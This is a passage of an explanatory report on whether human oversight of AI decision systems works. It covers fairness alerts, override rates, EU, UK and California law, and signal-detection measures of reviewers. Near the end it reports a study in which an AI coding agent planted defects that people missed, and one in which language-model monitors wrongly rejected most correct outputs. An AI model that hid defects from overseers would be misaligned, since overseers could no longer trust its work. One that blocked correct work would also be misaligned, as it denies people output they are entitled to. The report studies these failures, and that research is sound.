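| Gap in refusals by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Chance gap if half of candidates are refused | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The pattern is almost exactly what 48 unbiased people would have produced. With AI, the accuracy gaps are 2 to 3 points smaller than expected by chance, but that difference is about as large as the margin of error. For race, the difference is also nearly the same with the chart (2.6 points) as without it (2.5).

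The results don't show that the participants were unbiased either. If someone's true accuracy differed by 5 points between races, the average measured gap over 8 decisions would rise only from 26.7 to about 27. A measure this noisy could miss a moderate bias in every condition or a real benefit from the chart.

Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues used simulated data to check whether the different numbers of decisions would distort the results, and they reported no significant effect. But they did not publish the simulated gaps. With the absolute gaps used in the final analysis, a group of 48 unbiased people would show a significant fall in the gap between the 8-decision and 32-decision conditions more than nine times in ten, at the 5% level.

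One possible explanation is that the simulation kept the direction of each gap. Positive and negative gaps would then average out to zero however many decisions people made, so the simulation would have shown no problem. After pilot studies, Daish and colleagues switched to absolute gaps to stop opposite biases from cancelling out. Their strict correction for running many statistical tests only guards against chance findings, so it doesn't remove a distortion present in every test.

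Another reported improvement has a similar weakness. The share of refused candidates who reoffended, averaged across participants, rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. But half of all candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, which implies that more than 55% of all refused candidates reoffended, even without AI. The 45% average is probably lower because some participants refused very few people. Someone who refuses one candidate and is wrong scores 0%, and such scores are more common in a set of 8 candidates than in a set of 32.

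### A cleaner test of the chart

Researchers could partly fix this problem without new participants by repeatedly drawing 8 balanced decisions from each longer condition, recalculating the gaps, and comparing them with the gaps from the 8 decisions made without AI. They could also compare the 16 decisions each participant made with a high-bias chart to the 16 made with a low-bias chart. This second comparison would test most directly whether the warning changed anything, but Daish and colleagues do not report it.

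A new experiment should give every condition the same number of decisions and use an AI that really is unfair to one group. Some participants, chosen at random, would see an accurate warning, and others would see an equally prominent chart about something else. The researchers would measure whether the warning reduced the gap in its original direction and whether accuracy rose for the group the AI had treated unfairly.

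It would also need more people. With 48 participants making 32 decisions in each of two conditions, an experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more in the accuracy gap. Detecting a 5-point change would take about four times as many decisions.

### Explanations that reveal sex or a stand-in for it

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used an AI that treated men and women differently. They asked 350 Americans to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. In each round of ten applicants, the AI predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would. One version of the AI used gender directly, while another used the applicant's university and counted attendance at a women's college against them.

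Some participants also saw attributions. When these showed that gender had influenced the score, people were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair, but they approved fewer women than people who saw no attributions did. When the attributions showed only the university, people were no more likely to notice the unfairness, and they also approved fewer women.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the AI's predictions. Participants also had good reason to accept the predictions, because the researchers had constructed the data so that women were more often late, and people who saw attributions predicted more accurately.

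After the first round, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the AI's approval rate for women was only about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. This message was close to a fairness alert because it included a limit and a measured breach. Among people who weren't shown attributions, the message alone had no significant effect on their decisions or on how fair they thought the AI was.

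Some participants who saw universities also learned which ones were women's colleges. When they were shown no attributions, learning this made them more likely to call the AI unfair but did not make their decisions measurably fairer. They could not see how much the unfairness had affected any particular applicant.

The message worked better with attributions. When the AI used universities, people became more aware of the unfairness and approved men and women at more similar rates. When it used gender, they approved more women, but the ratio between the two approval rates did not improve significantly.

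This is the best evidence so far that explanations can make fairness alerts more effective. But everyone received the message between rounds, so there was no comparison group to measure the effect of practice alone. Attributions had also lowered women's approval rates in the first round, so some of the later improvement only reversed that drop.

When the AI used gender, participants who had attributions and the message turned away fewer people who would have repaid on time, but approved more who would have repaid late. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They had become more willing to approve applicants without clearly getting better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. That may be an acceptable way to narrow a gap, but an organisation could do so more consistently by changing the approval cut-off itself.

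### Noticing unfairness without correcting it

A study that measured only whether people thought an AI was fair would therefore have missed much of what happened. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that research on fairness relied mainly on people's opinions of the AI, and that only a few studies measured whether people followed biased recommendations.

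People who doubt an AI's fairness can make results less fair by overriding it. Goyal and colleagues describe work by Schoeffer and others in which people thought the AI was less fair when they saw explanations highlighting protected traits. Those who thought it less fair overrode it more often, including when this made the results less fair. Goyal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wang and others in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and the effect lasted after the researchers removed the AI's predictions.

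A low fairness rating from reviewers may still be useful to the people who maintain the model, because they can change how it treats all applicants. A reviewer who distrusts the model has to guess which applicants it treated unfairly.

### General warnings about errors

Another option is to tell reviewers at the start that the system makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this with 93 people, mostly psychology students. In each of two hiring tasks, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that overrated two applicants and underrated one. Beforehand, some participants read that similar systems make errors and were told to check all the relevant information.

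The warning made people check more. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for people given only basic instructions. But their choices were no better. The warned group picked an average of 4.4 of the five best applicants in both tasks, while the others picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second. Those scores left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit.

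The warned participants were still more satisfied with their choices, rating them 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. An employer that judged the warning by asking reviewers about it, or by counting the pages they opened, would wrongly conclude that it had improved hiring.

Another group read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They did not check significantly more than people given basic instructions. In *Check the box!*, people who checked more tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

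These errors concerned qualifications, not discrimination, and participants who opened the right page could see that an applicant lacked an essential requirement. A warning to check each file carefully is even less likely to help people notice a difference between groups.

### Overrides that widen the gap

Reviewers can also introduce unfairness that the model didn't have. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These stated preferences influenced choices about equally whether people used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that people might use a fair AI's ratings as a baseline to discriminate more precisely, but found no sign of it.

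Small differences in how reviewers override the software can add up to a gap between groups. Suppose the lender's reviewers see 400 men and 400 women a month, and the software recommends refusing 200 of each. The reviewers overturn 40 of the men's refusals and 20 of the women's, perhaps because they more readily believe a man who says his income will recover. Among the cases they review, 60% of men and 55% of women get a loan, although the software recommended approving 50% of each.

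Across the month's 5,000 men and 5,000 women, those 20 extra approvals widen the gap by 0.4 points. If the gap was 4.8 points in the software's recommendations, it is 5.2 in the final decisions, so human review has pushed the lender over its 5-point limit. Monitoring has to cover the final decisions too, because the gap in the recommendations alone is still within the limit.

Overrides can also narrow a gap without anyone noticing unfairness. In the earlier example, the lender refused 1,000 men and 1,300 women. If reviewers overturned 10% of these refusals regardless of sex, they would approve 100 more men and 130 more women. The gap would shrink from 6 points to 5.4, only because more women had been refused. To find out whether reviewers treat groups differently, the lender has to compare how often they override similar recommendations for each group.

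EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. As in the parole study, small samples are a problem. If one reviewer overturns 10 of 50 men's refusals and 5 of 50 women's, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates across the whole team, 40 of 200 and 20 of 200, would be much harder to attribute to chance, so the lender may find a bias in the team's overrides months before it can tell any individual reviewer about theirs.

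## What makes oversight real rather than nominal

Oversight is nominal unless someone is able and willing to act when a wrong refusal or a bias in a team's overrides is found. Nominal oversight can be hard to recognise, because a reviewer who approves everything unread leaves almost the same records as one who checks carefully but usually agrees.

### Four conditions and how each can fail

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise them:

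- Causal power: the overseer has the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it.
- Self-control: the overseer is in charge of their own actions and is not, for example, exhausted or drunk.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

EDPS describes several public failures of oversight, including cases where the overseers lacked power or knowledge. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a risk score for severe violence between partners. They had power, but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the score.

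Oversight failed for lack of self-control in Arizona in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. Watching a machine that rarely fails is dull, so an organisation can expect people's attention to drift.

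Robodebt is the clearest example of intended oversight failing in practice. This Australian scheme compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff could in theory check and overrule the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

The EDPS gives a similar list but, instead of self-control, requires "agency", which means that the overseer must be able to override the system when appropriate. An exhausted reviewer with full authority meets the EDPS conditions but not those of Sterz and colleagues, so an organisation should check for tiredness as well as authority.

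The claim that oversight is effective when these conditions are met is true almost by definition, because "enough knowledge" means whatever amount lets the overseer deal with the risk. An organisation can use the conditions as a checklist to find out what is missing, but it can't use them to predict how many errors it will prevent by filling the gaps.

### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues built a more detailed framework after a research seminar in 2025. It separates the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from the oversight layer, where people watch that work and intervene. The oversight layer usually includes at least real-time oversight, systemic oversight, and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces laws and contracts. For instance, a hospital's compliance officer might respond to patients' reports by requiring that a model be retrained.

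People working in each of these layers need a way to report problems to the others. Suppose the lender's reviewer notices that the software has misread the incomes of four self-employed applicants in one week. She can correct those four files but not the software, which has probably made the same mistake with applicants outside the warning zone whom nobody reviewed. Unless she can report the pattern to someone who maintains the model, her real-time oversight won't help those other applicants.

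The framework has three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information has to be available in time, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Each calls for a different remedy. Better interface design won't help a reviewer who lacks the applicant's recent bank statements, and a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for needs something other than more documents.

Intervention also requires capability and feasibility. Capability covers the overseer's authority, skills, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Feasibility is whether the intervention is available and practical, given its cost, effort and urgency. For example, a manager may have full authority to suspend the lender's automatic refusals, but doing so would create about 15 extra hours of reviewing a day. If the lender has no staff to do that work, the manager's authority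 is mostly nominal.

Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. These trials suggest the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it prevents harm.

### A reviewer with 12 minutes and a target

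The lender's reviewer has a target of five cases an hour, but otherwise seems to be in a good position. She has 12 minutes per case, the applicant's file, an explanation of the score and written authority to overrule it.

Suppose a reviewer has an average of 12 minutes per case. She needs 8 minutes to confirm the software's decision and 28 to override it, because an override means phoning the applicant, correcting the record and writing a justification. If she overrides a share x of her cases, the average case takes 8 + 20x minutes, so she can stay within the limit only if she overrides no more than 20% of cases.

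If her manager raises the target to six cases an hour, she has to average 10 minutes a case and can override at most 10% of decisions. The 20% increase in the target has halved the share she can override. At seven and a half cases an hour, she can't override any, although her written authority is the same as before. Gaube and colleagues name productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one of the ways organisations undermine oversight.

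Blame can have the same effect. Suppose the reviewer discovers that an applicant's missed payment was the bank's mistake, and she now puts the applicant's risk of default at 10% instead of 21%. At the earlier figures, the loan would earn the lender an average of $300. But if she approves it and the applicant defaults, her name is on the override. If she confirms the refusal, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so refusing is safer for her.

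The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. The professionals interviewed for the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending study likewise put their employers' interests ahead of their own views of fairness.

The lender could fix both incentives. In this example, an override takes as long as three and a half confirmations, so counting it as three and a half cases towards the target would remove the penalty. Managers could also examine a sample of confirmed refusals as closely as they examine overrides that end in default, so that agreeing with the software would carry some risk too.

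Motivation also depends on what the work is like. In four small workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, more insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. The workshops don't show whether providing these things would make them more accurate.

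### Public systems that staff rarely overruled

Staff have rarely overridden the algorithm in some public systems. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers in public employment offices changed the algorithm's category for about 0.6% of job seekers. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the system in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

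These figures are good reasons to investigate, but a low override rate doesn't prove that oversight is nominal. For example, two systems might each decide 1,000 cases. In each, staff override 40 decisions, of which 36 were wrong and 4 were right.

| | System wrong in 50 cases | System wrong in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Share of errors corrected | 72% | 12% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 18 | 268 |

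The staff in both columns agree with the software 96% of the time. Those in the left-hand column are doing excellent work, but those in the right-hand column miss almost nine errors in ten.

The override rate limits how many errors people can have corrected, because each override can fix at most one wrong decision. If the Polish algorithm put 5% of job seekers in the wrong category, advisers who changed 0.6% of categories corrected at most about one error in eight. Police who depart from VioGén in 5% of cases could be correcting all of its errors if it is wrong 5% of the time, but at most a quarter of them if it is wrong 20% of the time.

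The case against the Polish system is the strongest because it rests on more than the override rate. Besides the local managers who discouraged or banned overrides, EDPS lists excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidelines on when to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a category fitted the person. The override rates for VioGén and RisCanvi aren't enough to establish whether oversight was real without similar evidence about how staff worked and how often the systems were wrong.

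Override rates can also miss human influence. An adviser who thinks a category is wrong may re-enter some of the job seeker's answers until the software produces a better category, and the records will show that the adviser agreed with the software. A low override rate may be sensible if staff see only the data the model uses, but then the organisation gains little from having them review its decisions.

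### Assumptions that hide weak oversight

EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about overseeing automated decisions, including that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a system called HART to classify suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to EDPS they frequently followed the system's recommendation. EDPS therefore suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made decisions by itself.

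Experts can also be misled by a machine. In an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Explanations don't always prevent this. When 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations made their choices less accurate.

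Organisations may also assume that people can make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its suppliers counted on doctors to catch the mistakes. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it with confidence.

EDPS's evidence varies in strength. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead experts. Watson, Robodebt and Ofqual became well known because they went wrong, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often.

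### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. The Act also lists emergency triage of patients. Its credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 14 sets out the oversight duties (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording as of 27 July 2026). Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation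 using it), or do both.

The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things:

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean at the lender | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Knowing that the model has seen few foreign incomes | How much understanding is enough |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training with cases the model got wrong | Whether awareness changes decisions |
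| Interpret the output correctly | Attributions, similar cases and the model's track record | Whether these improve judgement |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A working way to overturn a refusal | Whether targets make overrides costly |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A way to suspend automatic refusals | Who decides when to stop, and on what evidence |

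These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room for judgement. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the law also says that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate.

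Article 14 covers knowledge and power fairly well but barely addresses intentions. A lender could satisfy all five points with a well-designed screen and then set a target that leaves overseers no time to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the provision doesn't mention time or targets.

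*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) concludes that the Act only partly supports oversight as a means to fairness. It criticises how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and the lack of rules on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last.

Deployers may also struggle to get the information they need. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how to apply the Act to a recruitment system built on another company's language model. If that company withholds technical details, the firm selling the recruitment system may be unable to show that the system complies, and the employer may be unable to oversee it properly. In the design they describe, software reads the CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters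 make the final choice. Recruiters who see only the shortlist can't consider a good candidate whom the software left off it.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Other parts of the Act started to apply on 2 August 2026, which may be why some guides still give that date for everything.

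If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules will apply only once its design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore use an old scoring system for years without coming under Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amending regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but relaxed a related duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

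Another change could make fairness alerts easier to run. Providers and deployers may now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow conditions on security, access and deletion. Some lenders can therefore legally measure gaps that they could otherwise only estimate, though they aren't required to.

Technical standards are also late. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Providers still have no official standard for testing whether a system is "effectively overseen".

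### When human involvement counts in Europe

Data-protection law already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

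An organisation could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does nothing. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this with 2018 guidance that requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A person who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

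Having a person at the end of the process is therefore not enough to take a score outside Article 22. The ruling also makes override rates legally important, apart from what they show about reviewers' judgement. If a lender's reviewers agree with an agency's scores 98% of the time because the scores are very good, the lender may be making few mistakes, but the agreement could still suggest that the score decides the outcome. The lender's best answer would be a record of what other evidence the reviewers examined and how it affected their decisions.

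Requiring two people to agree on a decision offers little protection if neither can investigate the case properly. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that at least two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. The court found that this involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

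### The tests in Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics such as reliability or behaviour.

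The Act also made it easier for organisations to use solely automated decisions. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, an organisation can automate the whole process if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. It therefore has less reason to pretend that a person is involved. But a person who is refused may get a human review only afterwards, and only if they ask for it.

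California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, define human involvement more precisely. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until January 2027 to comply with the rules for it. A person counts as involved only if they:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output,
2. review and analyse that output and any other relevant information, and
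3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who reads only a candidate's score would fail this test, and so would one whose manager forbids overrides. A recruiter who opens every file but has 30 seconds for each is a harder case, because the regulations set no minimum time. The outcome would depend on whether 30 seconds of reading counts as analysis.

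None of these tests requires evidence that the reviewer makes better decisions than the software. They cover the reviewer's knowledge, powers and conduct, which are easier to prove in court. A lender could pass them all with reviewers who overturn as many good decisions as bad ones.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms by promising that a person will catch the errors.

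The promise of human oversight can also shift blame to the person who was supposed to be watching the system, because when it fails, that person is easier to identify than the managers who bought it or the developers who built it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

They draw a different conclusion, however, because they treat oversight as one safety measure among several and judge it by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They see the failures in Poland and Australia as reasons to give overseers more time, authority and support. There is some evidence that this can work, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught some wrong scores. But the staff worked under unusually good conditions, and no trial has yet shown that following the framework by Gaube and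 colleagues reduces harm.

The EDPS similarly argues that oversight should complement a sound system instead of compensating for a bad one. Among other things, it suggests having two people review important decisions. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the lender still catches only 50%, even though the monthly workload rises from 160 hours to 320. Independent reviews are therefore much more useful, but letting either reviewer overturn a decision also leads to more wrong overrides.

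EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into oversight. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who oversee it and publish the results of their performance tests. People affected by a decision could challenge it in court.

Green's alternative would also allow human review, but a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead. Both sides therefore want testing, and they differ mainly over whether an organisation may rely on oversight before showing that it works.

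They also tend to compare oversight with different baselines. Suppose an agency's caseworkers are wrong in 6% of decisions, an algorithm would be wrong in 10%, and overseers would reduce that to 8%. Oversight works compared with the algorithm alone, since it removes a fifth of the errors. But if the agency could adopt the algorithm only by promising oversight, making that promise raises the error rate from 6% to 8%. If the algorithm were instead wrong in 4% of decisions and overseers reduced that to 3%, making the same promise would halve the agency's error rate.

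Without those error rates, neither argument is enough to decide a particular case. Until the lender has measured what its reviewers correct, the cautious course is to choose whether to use the model and where to set its limits as if nobody were reviewing the decisions.

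## Testing whether the alert system works

The lender has to know which of the software's outputs were wrong to measure what its reviewers correct, and ordinary records don't show that. It can have experts re-check a sample of cases, or add cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. Both methods work on old applications before launch and on live ones afterwards.

The lender also has to decide how much it expects of its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels. At the lowest, people take over when the software fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, they detect its errors. At the highest, people and software together do better than either alone, which also requires reviewers to leave correct outputs unchanged.

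### What to log

For every alert, the lender should record when the software sent it, when a reviewer opened it, what the reviewer decided and when the decision took effect. These times give the delay from alert to action and the share of alerts that reviewers answered in time. The share matters more, because an average delay leaves out alerts that nobody answered. If a bank's analysts answer 70 of 100 fraud alerts, typically within ten minutes, the typical delay looks excellent even though 30 payments went through unreviewed. The log should also show whether an override lasted, since Park and colleagues found doctors re-entering orders they had withdrawn after an alert.

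Next, the lender has to separate right overrides from wrong ones. Suppose its reviewers handle 800 cases in a month, confirming 640 of the software's decisions and overriding 160. Senior staff re-check 60 cases of each kind without knowing what the reviewer decided. They include confirmed decisions because re-checking only the overrides would reveal none of the errors that reviewers missed. The senior staff agree with 36 of the 60 overrides and find errors in 6 of the 60 confirmed decisions. Scaled up to the whole month, these results imply that the reviewers corrected about 96 errors, missed 64 and overturned 64 good decisions. They therefore caught about 60% of the wrong outputs (96 of 160) and wrongly overrode about 10% of the right ones (64 of 640).

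*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) describes a workable way to re-check dismissed alerts. The researchers sampled 300 cases in which doctors had dismissed a warning about a drug that can harm the kidneys. One researcher applied written criteria to the patient's record, a physician then reviewed each case, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement was 0.93 on the scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.28 in the Seoul study. The assessors did not know how often each doctor dismissed alerts, so a doctor's reputation was less likely to influence them.

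The lender should keep all these figures separately for each group, along with the final decisions. Reviewers might catch most wrongful refusals of men and few wrongful refusals of women, and the overall catch rate would not show the difference.

### Numbers that look like success

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses people overseeing AI that writes and tests software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing at all. A lack of overrides is a sensible warning sign only if the reviewer has handled enough cases. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who handles 100 cases has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors, and in that case should override nothing.

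Reviewers can make poor decisions even when the two rates match. In the month described above, both were 20%, yet two in five overrides were mistakes.

Asking reviewers how well the system works is even less reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes planted a defect. People readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that the checks didn't catch, while feeling highly confident. Many had done only generic checking that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. High confidence didn't indicate accuracy in the Feedzai experiment either.

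### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory, treating an error in the software's output as the "signal". The theory assumes that the reviewer suspects an error to some degree in every case. The suspicion is stronger on average when the output is wrong, but some correct outputs raise more suspicion than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides the output when the suspicion is strong enough.

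Two rates are enough to estimate both parts of this process. H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to override, and a negative c means the reviewer overrides readily.

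Suppose the lender adds explanations to its alerts and gets these results:

| | Alert without explanation | Alert with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (H) | 60% | 75% |
| Right outputs overridden (F) | 10% | 22% |
| d′ | 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5 | 0.67 + 0.77 ≈ 1.4 |
| c | (1.28 − 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.5 | (0.77 − 0.67) / 2 ≈ 0.05 |

The catch rate has risen, but d′ is slightly lower than before, and nearly all the change is in c. Reviewers intervene more often but are no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The lender could have got the same result by telling reviewers to override more readily, without any explanation. At the original d′, reviewers who overrode 22% of right outputs would have caught about 78% of wrong ones. If the explanation had helped reviewers tell them apart, they might have caught 75% of wrong outputs while overriding only 10% of right ones, a d′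 of about 2.0.

The same calculation can show why reviewers overturn refusals more often for one group than another. Suppose they overturn 70% of wrongful refusals and 16% of justified ones for men, but only 50% and 6% for women. Their d′ is about 1.5 for both groups, so they tell wrongful refusals from justified ones about equally well. But they require more evidence before overturning a refusal for a woman, and better explanations are unlikely to fix that.

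Percent correct can also mislead in the other direction, by making two people who are equally good at telling items apart look different. Wixted compares two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test. Both have a d′ of 2.0, and the second scores lower only because of a strong tendency to answer yes. Wixted also warns that the test must include both kinds of item. If every decision in the test needed overriding, a reviewer who overrode everything would look perfect.

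The formulas break down at rates of 0% and 100%, so testers adjust those rates slightly. A reviewer who catches all 25 errors in a test counts as having caught 24.5, or 98%. The theory also assumes that reviewers' impressions vary as much for right outputs as for wrong ones. If that seems doubtful, the lender can ask reviewers how sure they are and use the answers to trace how the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) rise together as the criterion loosens. This method requires fewer assumptions.

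### When the overseers are language models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to five language models that were checking another AI's work. The results don't show how people would behave, but they are directly relevant to organisations that use one model to screen another's outputs.

The models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a limited budget. Each wrong recommendation failed exactly one requirement, and a customer review showing the failure was always on the screen. Some recommendations came with no explanation of how the AI had reached them, while others came with a description of the checks it had supposedly made, at one of three levels of detail.

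Chen and colleagues tested whether a thorough-looking account would fool overseers into accepting errors, and found that it made them more suspicious. Between no account and the most elaborate one, wrongful rejections rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, meaning that the overseers had become readier to reject everything, while d′, which measures how well they distinguished errors from correct outputs, rose from 2.4 to 2.7. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that they had become worse at spotting errors.

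Wrongful rejections clearly rose, but the evidence that d′ held steady is weaker. The overseers caught nearly every error, and d′ is very sensitive to small changes when the detection rate is near 100%. They missed about four of 285 wrong recommendations without an explanation and none with the most elaborate one. If they had still missed four with that explanation, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. Errors that are harder to spot would give a better test.

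Two of the models barely changed, while the worst went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut that rate to 65%. The worst model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so an organisation couldn't have used its confidence to filter out its mistakes.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

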